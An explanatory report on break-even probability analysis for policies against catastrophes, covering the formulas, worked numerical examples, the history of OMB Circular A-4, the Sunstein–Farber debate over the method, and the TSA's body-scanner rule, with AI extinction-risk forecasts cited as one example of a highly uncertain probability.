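# Break-even probability analysis for catastrophic risk policies

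## How a break-even probability is calculated

Break-even probability analysis is a way to judge whether a policy against a catastrophe is worth its cost when nobody can say with confidence how likely the catastrophe is. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the analyst multiplies the probability of the catastrophe by the harm it would cause and compares the result with the cost of the policy. In a break-even analysis, the analyst starts with the cost and the harm, and calculates how likely the catastrophe would have to be for the policy to just pay for itself. The analyst then has to judge only whether the real probability is above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating the probability itself.

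The method is most useful for events that are very rare or have never happened. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, gives runaway AI, climate tipping points and pandemics from novel viruses as examples, and warns that ignoring such outcomes because their probability is hard to measure could seriously skew an analysis. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses the same problem, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which regulators can describe the bad outcome but cannot assign it a probability.

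The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal regulations, offered agencies this method in *Circular No. A-4* (2023), its guide to weighing the costs and benefits of rules. The circular called it "threshold" or "break-even" analysis. One use it mentioned is when an agency can estimate the damage from a catastrophe, but a rule's effect on the catastrophe's probability is unclear. The agency can then show how far the rule would have to lower that probability for its benefits to exceed its costs.

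The unknown in a break-even calculation can also be a value, such as the worth of an animal. The law blog Legal Planet's post *Unquantified Benefits* describes a hypothetical project with $60 million of benefits and $55 million of costs that would also kill a thousand sea otters. The net benefit is $5 million, or $5,000 per otter, so the regulator only has to decide whether an otter is worth more than that. This can still be hard to decide because, according to the post, people may answer differently when the $5 million is presented as fifty cents from each of ten million people.

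### Benefit, loss and the value of a statistical life

A policy against a catastrophe buys a lower chance of a loss. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, write its benefit as a product of three factors:

expected benefit = baseline probability × loss × effectiveness

The baseline probability is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if the government does nothing new. The loss is the monetary value of everything the catastrophe would destroy. Effectiveness is the share of the risk that the policy removes, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). Writing in Slate, the same two authors illustrated these three quantities with a dangerous curve in a road. Each year there is some chance of an accident, which would take lives and damage property. A safety measure can make accidents rarer, as warning signs do, or less harmful,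 as a crash barrier does. Effectiveness covers both, because a measure that halves the damage has the same expected benefit as one that halves the chance.

"Expected" here means the average weighted by probability. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion in a given year is an expected loss of $1 billion. This is the average over many such years, although the loss in any single year would be either zero or $100 billion.

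Expressing the loss in money requires a monetary value for deaths, usually the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If a million people would each pay $12 to reduce that risk by one in a million, together they would pay $12 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $12 million. OMB stresses that the VSL is not the price of any identifiable person's life and applies only to small changes in risk, a restriction that becomes a serious problem when the risk is to everybody. As of 2022, agencies typically used central values of $10 million to $12 million. The values rise with prices and incomes. The US Department of Transportation yearly updates the figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2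 million for 2025.

### From the benefit to the threshold

A policy breaks even when its expected benefit equals its cost. Write C for the yearly cost, L for the loss, p for the baseline probability per year and e for effectiveness. Then

p × e × L = C

The product p × e is the fall in the yearly probability that the policy brings about. Dividing both sides by L isolates it and gives the break-even reduction:

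break-even reduction = C ÷ L

This figure depends only on the cost and the loss, so an analyst can work it out while knowing nothing about the baseline or about how well the policy works. Dividing by e as well gives the break-even probability:

break-even probability = C ÷ (e × L)

Mueller and Stewart use this second formula. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, solve for the remaining unknown, the rule's effectiveness. They divide the cost by an estimate of the baseline expected loss, p × L, to find the lowest effectiveness at which the rule breaks even. If the expected loss is half as large, the rule has to be twice as effective. An answer above 1 means that the rule cannot break even, because it would have to remove more than all of the risk. A rule that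 saves money on balance needs no threshold. LaTourrette and Willis acknowledge that the calculation shows what a rule has to achieve but provides no evidence that the rule will achieve it.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, a policy costs $2 billion a year and guards against a catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people and destroy $300 billion of property. Valuing each death at $12 million puts the loss of life at $1.2 trillion and the total loss at $1.5 trillion. All calculations for this example, here and below, are original to this report.

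Dividing $2 billion by $1.5 trillion gives a break-even reduction of 0.00133, or about 0.13 percentage points a year. The policy therefore breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the catastrophe by one in 750. If it removes a fifth of the risk, the baseline probability must be at least five times that reduction for the policy to break even, which is about 0.67% a year or one catastrophe every 150 years. At that baseline, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.0067)¹⁰, or roughly 6.5%.

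Four-fifths of the loss in this example rests on the VSL. Even so, switching to the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million only brings the break-even probability down from 0.67% to 0.58%. Effectiveness matters far more, and for many policies against rare events it is the number with the least evidence behind it. It therefore makes sense to work out the threshold for several values:

| Effectiveness | Break-even probability per year | Equivalent frequency | Chance over ten years |
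|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.67% | once in 38 years | 24% |
| 10% | 1.33% | once in 75 years | 13% |
| 20% | 0.67% | once in 150 years | 6.5% |
| 50% | 0.27% | once in 375 years | 2.6% |
| 100% | 0.13% | once in 750 years | 1.3% |

Each row is a point on the break-even curve, the set of combinations of probability and effectiveness at which the policy's net benefit is zero. An estimate of 20% effectiveness and a 1% yearly probability is above the curve, since it implies an expected benefit of $3 billion for a cost of $2 billion. In the bottom row, the policy eliminates the risk entirely, so the break-even probability equals the break-even reduction. If the baseline probability is under 0.13% a year, the policy's cost exceeds its expected benefit however well it works.

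OMB draws the same kind of curve for a pollution rule whose two unknowns are its effectiveness and the value of a day's health. The rule costs $200 million a year and saves lives valued at $190 million, so the illness it prevents must be worth at least $10 million for it to break even. Pollution makes 100,000 people ill for an average of two days a year each. The rule breaks even if it prevents all of those days and a day is worth $50, if it prevents half and a day is worth $100, or if it prevents a tenth and a day is worth $500. Someone who is sure that a sick day costs more than $100 therefore doesn't need to know whether the rule prevents half of them or nearly all.

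### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Readers can easily confuse the baseline probability with the reduction in probability. In the invented example, the policy breaks even at a reduction of 0.13 percentage points, which requires a baseline five times as large, 0.67%. Someone who approves the policy because the catastrophe seems more likely than 0.13% has compared the baseline with the wrong figure.

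Mueller and Stewart misdescribe one of their own break-even figures. They assume that $75 billion of extra yearly spending on US homeland security removes 45% of the risk, and find that it breaks even against attacks costing $100 million each if there are 1,667 of them a year. They describe these as attacks the spending would have to avert, but in their formula 1,667 is the number that would succeed without the spending. The number averted is 45% of that, or 750, which is also $75 billion divided by $100 million. Their conclusion still holds, because 750 foiled attacks a year is hardly more believable than 1,667. An answer above one a year, like this one, is a frequency rather than a probability, and the calculation still works as long as everyone reads it that way.

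Mixing time periods causes larger errors. Costs are usually given per year, while forecasts often cover a decade or a century. If an analyst sets the ten-year probability of 6.5% against the invented policy's yearly cost of $2 billion, the benefit appears to be $19.5 billion, nearly ten times the cost, when the policy only breaks even. An analyst also has to spread one-off costs over the years in which the policy works before comparing them with a yearly risk. LaTourrette and Willis did this with a ten-year horizon for both costs and losses.

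Policies also create risks of their own. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2024) treats these as costs but lets its analysts enter them as negative benefits, called "disbenefits" or "countervailing risks". Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that new airport security caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year, because the delays and added costs led some short-haul passengers to drive instead. If the invented policy caused 50 deaths a year in a similar way, they would add $600 million to its cost and raise the break-even probability from 0.67% to 0.87%.

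Displacement is harder to spot. Terrorists who find one target well guarded may pick another, and LaTourrette and Willis warn that an analysis built around a single scenario will then count a risk as removed when the measure has only moved it. Suppose a policy cuts the yearly chance of one catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points and raises the chance of another, equally bad, by 0.1. The net reduction is 0.1 points, which is less than the hypothetical policy needs to break even.

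### Deciding with a range of probabilities

People who cannot name a probability can often still name a range, and a range may be enough. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one face certainly has it, and at most 4/6, because two certainly do not. Lohn calls these figures Belief and Plausibility. (With experts who contradict each other they can stop behaving as simple bounds on the probability, as he cautions.)

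Whatever the hidden faces show, a bet on the star is good if it is worth taking at any chance above one in ten, and bad if it needs a chance of three in four. A bet that needs an even chance could be good or bad, depending on those faces.

The same reasoning applies to the invented policy, which has a threshold of 0.67% a year. If all credible estimates of the baseline probability lie between 1% and 4%, the policy's expected benefits exceed its cost, and disagreement within that range doesn't affect the decision. If they all lie between 0.01% and 0.3%, the expected benefits are less than the cost. If they range from 0.2% to 2%, they fall on both sides of the threshold and don't settle whether the policy is worthwhile.

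Estimates of a probability can differ enormously. Lohn cites a study in which sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, at 0.1%, while concerned forecasters put it at 25%, which is 250 times higher. A policy that needs a probability of only 0.01% passes on both estimates, and one that needs 40% fails on both. The two groups would disagree only about policies with thresholds between 0.1% and 25%. The period also matters, because the 25% covers the years to 2100 and would be about 0.38% a year if the risk were the same in each of 75 years.

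*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes the harsher view that such numbers have no place in policy. It argues that there is no class of similar past events from which to estimate the odds of extinction by AI, and no tested theory from which to derive them. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. Track records also help little with rare events. If an otherwise perfect forecaster never gave a probability below 1%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for a standard scoring rule to reliably expose the fault. The essay adds that AI researchers and forecasters may have systematic reasons to guess high, and that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a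 better justification than a guess.

This objection matters most when the threshold falls inside the spread of estimates, because the decision then depends on whose estimate to trust. It matters much less when the threshold lies far outside the spread. The suspicion that forecasters guess high is a reason to lower the bottom of the range. Doing so can overturn a finding that the probability is above the threshold, but not a finding that it is below.

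A government that declines to state a probability must still either adopt the policy or reject it. Judged by expected costs and benefits, rejecting the invented policy is the better choice if it would lower the yearly probability by less than 0.13 percentage points, and the worse choice if it would lower it by more. When the range straddles the threshold, a government that adopts the policy is therefore acting as if the probability were above the threshold, and one that rejects it is acting as if the probability were below. OMB similarly notes that analysts' work may imply a probability distribution even when nobody knows the true one, and says they should try to make that assumption explicit.

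A government can reject a policy without believing that the probability of catastrophe is below the break-even value. It may doubt the policy's assumed effectiveness, face legal obstacles, or expect to know more next year and be able to wait until then. Each of these reasons needs its own defence. Not knowing the probability is a weaker reason than it seems, because the same uncertainty applies to adopting the policy.

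### Averaging over rival models

A range of estimates that straddles the break-even probability often comes from rival models of the same danger, and an analyst may have some idea of how much to trust each one. Suppose one model puts the invented catastrophe at 0.1% a year, another puts it at 8%, and the first is nine times as likely to be right. The average, weighted by how likely each model is to be right, is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 8%, or 0.89% a year. This is above the 0.67% threshold, so an analyst who used only the more likely model would reject a policy that the weighted average supports.

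The models' probabilities should be combined with an arithmetic average, weighted by each model's chance of being right. If the first model is right, the policy loses $1.7 billion a year, and if the second is right, it gains $22 billion. With a 90% chance of the first and a 10% chance of the second, the expected gain is about $670 million a year. Because the benefit is proportional to the probability of the catastrophe, averaging the benefits over the models gives the same answer as averaging the probabilities first. Forecasters sometimes pool their estimates with a geometric mean, which damps extreme values. Here it would give a probability of about 0.15% and lead to rejecting a policy with a positive expected gain.

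The same reasoning applies when there is only one model and it is reassuring. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

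where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. They suppose that the argument has one chance in a thousand of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening. The second term alone is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. One in a thousand is probably generous to the report, too. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would end in retraction if every journal faced the scrutiny that the top ones do, and plenty of flawed papers never get that far.

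The chance of a mistake in a report doesn't matter for a policy with a threshold of 0.67%, since even a probability of one in a million is far below it. It matters when the loss is so large that the threshold is tiny. For example, a report's estimate of one in a billion is well below a threshold of one in ten million, but allowing for the chance that the report is mistaken raises the probability above that threshold.

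Averaging the probability alone can mislead if the policy works better under some models than others. Suppose the invented policy removes a fifth of the risk if the 0.1% model is right, but only a twentieth if the 8% model is right, perhaps because a danger that large has causes the policy does not address. The average baseline is still 0.89%, but the average reduction is only 0.058 percentage points a year, less than half of the 0.13 needed to break even. In such a case, the analyst has to calculate the reduction under each model and average those reductions instead of using the break-even probability.

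## US regulatory guidance and the dispute over its use

Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires US federal agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of significant regulations, and to adopt a rule only after a "reasoned determination" that its benefits justify its costs. Agencies must also consider benefits that are hard to quantify. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives instructions for these analyses in Circular A-4, and a branch of OMB, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews them. The circular's wording therefore influences how agencies deal with risks that they cannot measure. OMB rewrote the wording on break-even analysis in 2023 and restored the original in 2025.

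### The 2003 and 2023 texts

In the original Circular A-4, from September 2003, OMB wrote that agencies "should carry out" a threshold analysis whenever non-quantified effects are likely to be important, to determine how small the non-quantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefit fell to zero. In a second passage, OMB asked agencies only to consider such an analysis. In *Breaking Bad*, Farber (2014) read the 2003 text as a strong recommendation that still treated the break-even figure as one of several aids to a decision.

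OMB weakened the instruction in November 2023, writing in the revised circular that a threshold analysis "may be considered for inclusion", so an agency can omit one. But OMB also gave agencies much more help with the method. It added the passage on calculating how much a rule must reduce a catastrophe's probability, and it extended the method to cover how large the unknown effects would have to be to change which of several alternatives is best. It also warned agencies not to imply that the sign of the net benefit is certain when it isn't.

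OMB set out the pollution example from the previous section as a grid, which combines five levels of effectiveness with five values for a sick day and marks each combination as a gain, a loss or break-even. Working out the amounts from the same figures gives the following net benefits, in millions of dollars a year:

| Value of a sick day | 10% effective | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
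| $500 | 0 | +15 | +40 | +65 | +90 |
| $200 | −6 | 0 | +10 | +20 | +30 |
| $100 | −8 | −5 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| $67 | −9 | −7 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| $50 | −9 | −8 | −5 | −3 | 0 |

Ten of the 25 combinations are gains, ten are losses and five break even, but the largest gain is $90 million a year and the largest loss is only $10 million. If all 25 were equally likely, which is an arbitrary assumption, the rule's average net benefit would be about $9 million a year. This example shows why an analyst should report how far a policy might land from the break-even curve as well as on which side. Policies against catastrophes often have a similarly limited cost and a gain that could be many times larger.

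### Which version is in force

The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 was in effect for most final rules for only six weeks. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most final rules from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed the order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. OMB did so on 12 February.

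As of 24 June 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda included no later memorandum on Circular A-4, so the 2003 text appears to be the guidance in force in late 2026. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still argues for an update, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

Two months later, on 8 April 2025, OMB director Russell Vought also revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-94, a companion document that covers the analysis of federal programmes. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the version of October 1992 and kept the appendix of discount rates that OMB updates every year. The 2026 update, Vought's *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, does not apply to regulatory analysis.

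The passage on catastrophes appeared only in the rescinded version of Circular A-4, so agencies can no longer cite it as current guidance. They can still do the break-even calculation. If an agency cannot measure how much a policy would reduce the probability of a catastrophe, that reduction is a non-quantified benefit. The 2003 version, which is back in force, has a firmer instruction than the rescinded one to carry out a threshold analysis when such benefits are likely to matter.

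Executive Order 12866 also covers the repeal of rules, for which the calculation is reversed. Repealing the hypothetical policy from the previous section would save $2 billion a year, so repeal would be worthwhile if it raised the yearly probability of the catastrophe by less than 0.13 percentage points. An agency that cannot estimate how much a safety rule lowers a risk will usually find it just as hard to estimate how much repeal would raise it.

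### Sunstein's case for the method

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who headed OIRA from 2009 to 2012, gives the fullest defence of break-even analysis. At OIRA he often had to deal with benefits that agencies could not quantify. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) argues that agencies should quantify what they can, admit what they cannot, and then ask how high the unquantified benefits would have to be to justify the rule.

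Sunstein distinguishes three complaints people make when they call a benefit unquantifiable. Regulators may lack the facts, as when nobody knows how much a financial rule lowers the risk of another meltdown. They may have a number but doubt that it is the right basis for policy. Or they may think that a good such as human dignity is not equivalent to any amount of money. Sunstein is mainly concerned with the lack of facts, which he treats as a matter of degree, since even a confident estimate rests on probabilities.

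Sunstein also takes the other two complaints seriously. Even if people in wheelchairs would pay $200 a year for independent access to public toilets, he doubts that $200 must be the value of that access to them, because willingness to pay may be a poor measure of how much better their lives would be. The government may also want to promote equal opportunity for its own sake. He still thinks a regulator has to give dignity some value, because any decision about access will imply one.

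Sunstein offers agencies several ways to get from a break-even figure to a decision. The decision is easiest when an agency knows that the lower bound on benefits is clearly above the cost, or that the upper bound is clearly below it. Either bound may be a single estimate or an expected value.

Without such a bound, an agency can compare the unknown benefit with something that already has an official value. The VSL, about $9 million when Sunstein was writing, might serve as an upper limit for harms less serious than death. For example, an agency would struggle to defend a rule that costs $1 billion and prevents 50 non-fatal injuries, because it breaks even only if preventing each injury is worth $20 million, more than twice the value agencies then used for a death.

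When an agency has neither a bound nor a useful comparison, Sunstein recommends what he calls "conditional justification", in which the agency states what information is missing and under what conditions the benefits would exceed the costs. For the invented policy, it would write that the rule is justified if it lowers the yearly chance of the catastrophe by at least 0.13 percentage points, and that it does not know whether the rule will do so. This is honest, but it doesn't tell the agency whether to adopt the rule. Sunstein accepts that in rare cases regulators may have to choose without adequate reasons.

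### The rear-visibility camera rule

Sunstein's opening example is a 2014 US Department of Transportation rule requiring rear-visibility cameras in all new vehicles sold after 2018. The department expected the rule to cost between $546 million and $620 million, and possibly as much as $924 million. It estimated the quantified benefits at $265 million to $396 million, with a high-end estimate of $595 million.

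Sunstein concludes that on most reasonable assumptions, the costs exceeded the quantified benefits by at least $200 million. Comparing the ends of the two main ranges gives a gap of $150 million to $355 million. For the benefits to equal the costs, everything the department left out of its figures would have to be worth as much as this gap.

The department defended the rule by citing considerations missing from its cost-benefit estimates. Many of the victims are very young children, for whom the standard VSL may be too low. Some are run over by their own parents, who live with the anguish for the rest of their lives. Disabled and elderly people are also at risk and find it harder to protect themselves. The cameras also make driving and parking easier, a benefit the department could not quantify.

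A break-even calculation makes this list easier to judge. If all the quantified benefits rose in proportion to the VSL, the VSL would have to increase from $9 million to between $12.4 million and $21 million for benefits to equal costs. Someone who thinks a small child's death, including the grief of a parent who caused it, is 50% worse than the average death would use $13.5 million. That is enough if the break-even value is $12.4 million but not if it is $21 million.

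Easier parking can be tested in a similar way. If, for illustration, the rule put cameras into five million vehicles that would otherwise have had none, the missing benefits would have to be worth between $30 and $71 per vehicle. Drivers could say whether easier parking is worth that much to them, which is a much more concrete question than asking officials whether "nonquantifiable values" are worth $355 million.

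Break-even analysis suits the camera rule unusually well. The accidents happen every year, so the department had data on them, and the benefits without a dollar value resemble ones that already have one. Analysts have less to compare with when a rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Can agencies judge the bounds?

Daniel Farber, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Breaking Bad* as a reply to Sunstein. He accepts that break-even analysis is sometimes useful, but objects to making it the controlling test whenever costs and benefits are uncertain. He thinks doing so goes beyond OMB's own position. Farber points out that OMB regulates agencies much as agencies regulate businesses, so he thinks it should have to show that a method improves decisions in practice and does better than the alternatives, as an agency must for a rule.

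An agency uses break-even analysis because it cannot make a reliable point estimate, and Farber doubts that it can set reliable upper and lower bounds either. He agrees that the method works better when officials know a range, but he lists many reasons why they could set the bounds too low. Members of a close-knit group tend to talk each other out of doubts, and people look for evidence that supports what they already think. An agency that has approved similar projects for years without an accident may come to treat a small risk as zero. People also give too little weight to large future losses compared with smaller costs now.

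Farber's examples of disasters that the responsible agencies failed to anticipate include terrorists using passenger jets as weapons, a deep-water oil rig blowout, a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown, and poor residents being unable to leave New Orleans before a hurricane. The habits of mind behind these failures could also affect OIRA, which spends much of its time restraining agencies it considers overzealous.

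Sunstein could reply that these biases affect every method that relies on official judgement, including a qualitative one. Officials who are convinced that a blowout is impossible will not change their minds if they skip the calculation. A published threshold gives outsiders a specific claim to dispute. If an agency rejects the invented policy because it thinks the yearly probability is below 0.67%, an engineer who believes it is 2% can see that the disagreement affects whether the policy is justified.

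This answers only part of the objection, because Farber also worries that a neat calculation may make a subjective bound look more reliable than it is. He suggests expert elicitation, a structured survey of specialists from outside the agency, as a better way to deal with uncertain probabilities. The two methods work well together, because an agency can calculate the threshold first and then ask the specialists how likely the true figure is to exceed it. If their answers differ as much as the estimates of catastrophic risk from AI in the previous section, the survey will show the disagreement but not resolve it.

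### Cutting off the tail

Farber is especially concerned about tail risks, the unlikely outcomes at the extreme end of a range. A harm can be likely to fall well below the break-even point yet have a small chance of far exceeding it, as in the invented catastrophe with two rival models. He argues that it is a mistake to decide such cases by whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point.

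The size of the loss can also be uncertain, and an unlikely outcome can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose that a catastrophe, if it happens, has a 95% chance of killing 10,000 people and a 5% chance of killing two million. The expected number of deaths is 109,500, more than nine-tenths of which come from the less likely outcome. At $12 million per death, a policy costing $2 billion a year would break even if it lowered the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points. An analyst who dropped the 5% case as too speculative would get a break-even reduction of 1.7 points, about eleven times as high, and would probably reject the policy.

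Sunstein's framework allows agencies to use expected values as their bounds, and an expected value includes the tail, so the error Farber describes is a misuse of the method. Agencies may easily make this error, though, because they need some idea of the whole distribution to calculate an expected value, and they often use break-even analysis precisely because they have none.

In 2023, OMB warned that worst-case figures and bounds do not convey the full distribution of outcomes, and that bounds without central estimates are likely to overstate benefits. An analyst can err by leaving out the extreme case or by treating it as typical. Analysts can address both problems by calculating the break-even threshold with and without the extreme case and publishing both results.

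### Comparing unlike values

Farber's most detailed criticism is of Sunstein's comparisons with known values. Sunstein wrote that it would be hard to defend valuing a modest improvement in water quality, or the life of a sea otter, as highly as a human life. Farber replies that this seems obvious only because of the phrase "human life". The $9 million figure measures how much extra pay workers demand for slightly riskier jobs, not the moral worth of a person, and otters have no wages from which to derive a comparable figure.

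Otters' value to people comes from tourism, their effects on the ecosystem and the sacrifices that some people would make to protect them. Farber thinks this probably adds up to less than $9 million per otter, but he wouldn't be surprised by a higher figure for a blue whale. A slight improvement in a large body of water could easily be worth more than $9 million to a fishery. The relevant value of wheelchair access may be what the whole population would pay for fairness, which has little to do with a worker's trade-off between pay and safety.

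He shows that asking a different question can easily lead to the opposite answer. People might agree that keeping a gallon of a nasty pollutant out of a lake is worth the price of one cigarette, about 25 cents. If ten factories each discharge 12,000 gallons a day, stopping the discharges is worth $30,000 a day, or nearly $11 million a year. Anyone who agreed to the 25 cents has therefore valued cleaner water more highly than a statistical life.

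In a 2022 Legal Planet post, Farber suggests two ways to make such judgements less arbitrary. Economists who design surveys about the value of nature have learned that some ways of asking give more meaningful answers, and regulators could question themselves in the same ways. Congress may also have settled part of the question. In one rule with unquantified risks, the EPA relied on a congressional policy of protecting the most vulnerable people. Farber adds that extra analysis takes staff time and delays rules, and the delay does harm when a rule would do a lot of good.

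In *Breaking Bad*, Farber goes further and asks why an official's intuition about otters should count for more than a bus driver's. He prefers to survey the public because they are more representative than officials and less exposed to lobbying. Sunstein has reservations about such surveys because people's answers hardly change with the size of the environmental problem. He suspects the answers reflect a desire for moral satisfaction. Some economists share his doubts, but others believe careful survey design can address most of them.

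The objection is weaker for catastrophes in which most of the harm consists of deaths, because the analyst can use the VSL to compare one small risk of dying with another, and the probability is the main unknown. The objection applies fully when the loss includes things with no market price, such as the end of a culture or species.

### Passing the test does not make a policy the best one

A policy that breaks even is better than doing nothing, but it may still be worse than a stricter policy, a cheaper one or a different approach. Farber argues that break-even analysis encourages agencies to overlook this, because it frames the decision as a choice between the proposal as it stands and no regulation.

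Farber takes his example from the US Department of Justice's 2012 standards for preventing rape in prisons. The department's analysis valued the forcible rape of an adult prisoner at $310,000 or $480,000, depending on the method. Farber has little confidence in either figure. They imply that someone would accept a yearly one-in-a-hundred chance of rape in return for about $4,000 in extra pay. But the proposed standards passed the break-even test so easily that the exact value hardly mattered, and several commenters urged the department to strengthen the standards.

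The department refused, arguing that some states might not fully carry out stricter standards because of the cost. Farber considers this irrelevant to the comparison, since a state that does less also spends less. The department also suggested that some states would give up on the standards entirely if they became too expensive, or would take the money from other vital work. These would be good reasons if true, because a state that gave up would also lose the benefits of the weaker standards, but Farber objects that the department had no evidence for them. He concedes that a determined agency can find an excuse under any method, but thinks a pass-or-fail test makes it easier.

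The invented policy shows what such a test can miss. The original version costs $2 billion a year and removes 20% of the risk. Suppose that a stricter version costs $4 billion and removes 35%. On its own, the stricter version breaks even at a baseline probability of 0.76% a year, compared with 0.67% for the original, so it looks slightly worse. The net benefits, in billions of dollars a year, depend on the baseline:

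| Baseline probability per year | Original version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| 0.8% | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| 1% | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| 4% | +10.0 | +17.0 |

To find where the better choice changes, the analyst divides the extra cost by the extra benefit per unit of probability:

break-even baseline between two versions = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ ((e₂ − e₁) × L)

Here C₁ and e₁ are the cost and effectiveness of the original version, C₂ and e₂ are those of the stricter version, and L is the loss of $1.5 trillion. The stricter version costs $2 billion more and is 15 percentage points more effective, so the two versions have equal net benefits at a baseline probability of 0.89% a year. Neither version is worthwhile below 0.67%, the original is better between 0.67% and 0.89%, and the stricter version is better above 0.89%. If all credible estimates lie between 1% and 4%, an agency that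 stops after finding that the original passes the break-even test will choose the wrong version, and at 4% it will forgo $7 billion a year in expected net benefits.

Sunstein can therefore answer this objection by running the test between alternatives as well as against doing nothing. In its 2023 text, OMB invited agencies to do this by asking what would change the ranking of the alternatives. The threshold question in the 2003 text covers only the point of zero net benefit, so rescinding the 2023 text removed the wording that best answered Farber's objection. Agencies still have a reason to compare alternatives, because under Executive Order 12866 they should choose the approach with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires another.

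### When nobody can assign a probability

Farber argues that decision theory offers more rigorous tools than break-even analysis when experts disagree about which model of a danger is right. One ranks each option by a weighted average of its best and worst expected results across the models. Another, from the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, combines the likelihood of each model with the decision maker's dislike of being wrong about which one is true.

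Both can be applied to the two rival models of the invented catastrophe, which put its yearly probability at 0.1% and 8%. Without the policy, the expected loss is $1.5 billion a year under the first model and $120 billion under the second. With the policy, the expected loss plus the policy's cost is $3.2 billion a year under the first and $98 billion under the second. Under the weighted-average rule, the policy is better if the worse model gets a weight of more than 7.2%. An ordinary expected-value calculation gives the same threshold, but in that calculation the 7.2% is the probability that the worse model is right.

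The Klibanoff-Marinacci-Mukerji approach can give a very different answer. Suppose the decision maker dislikes large expected losses so much that they count each one as its square. The policy is then worthwhile if the 8% model has more than a 0.17% chance of being right. This is about a fortieth of the previous figure, and the drop comes entirely from the change in attitude to uncertainty. Farber acknowledges that the approach is hard to apply, because someone has to specify that attitude and put numerical weights on the models.

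These tools therefore also have break-even points. They may handle disagreement between models better than a single threshold, but they replace an uncertain probability with a weight or an attitude that is just as open to dispute. An agency that used them would do well to publish the value of that weight or attitude at which its decision changes.

Farber also mentions safe minimum standards, which rule out courses of action known to be dangerous, and limits on the probability of specified bad outcomes. These may suit a regulator who thinks that some losses are unacceptable no matter how much it costs to prevent them. But a limit on probability doesn't help a regulator who has no estimate of that probability.

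Sunstein later addressed that situation in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. He rejects the view, common in economics, that people can always assign a probability if pressed. When they can't, a natural response is to follow the maximin rule and choose the option with the least bad worst case. Sunstein sees the rule's appeal but finds serious problems with it when eliminating the worst case is very costly, means giving up large benefits, or creates uncertain dangers of its own.

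The invented policy removes only a fifth of the risk, so the catastrophe could still happen. The worst outcome with the policy is the catastrophe plus its $2 billion cost, which is slightly worse than the catastrophe alone. Maximin applied to outcomes would therefore reject the policy, even if it removed 99% of the risk. Maximin applied to the two models' expected losses favours the policy, because the worst expected loss is $98 billion with it and $120 billion without it. But an official needs the models' probabilities to calculate those losses, and under true Knightian uncertainty nobody has them.

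## Airport, border and infrastructure security rules

US security agencies can estimate what a terrorist attack would cost but rarely have a defensible estimate of how likely one is. The Department of Homeland Security has therefore published break-even figures for several of its rules. It calculated how often airport body scanners would have to prevent the loss of an airliner to break even, and what percentage of all US terrorism risk the rule on travel documents at the land border would have to remove.

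### Body scanners

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, began installing body scanners in 2008 because they can reveal non-metallic explosives that metal detectors miss. In 2011, a federal court ordered the agency to take public comments on their use, and one commenter suggested a break-even analysis. TSA included one in its final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016).

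TSA put the cost of the scanners at $204.57 million a year, averaged over 2008 to 2017 at a discount rate of 7%. It then imagined a passenger detonating a bomb on each of five types of aircraft and killing everyone on board. The calculation for an Airbus A320 has four steps:

1. The aircraft holds 156 people and is 85% full on average, so 132.6 people die.
2. At $9.1 million per death, the loss of life is $1,206.7 million.
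3. Replacing the aircraft and paying for the emergency response adds $97.9 million, for a total loss of $1,304.6 million.
4. Dividing the total by the yearly cost of $204.57 million gives 6.38.

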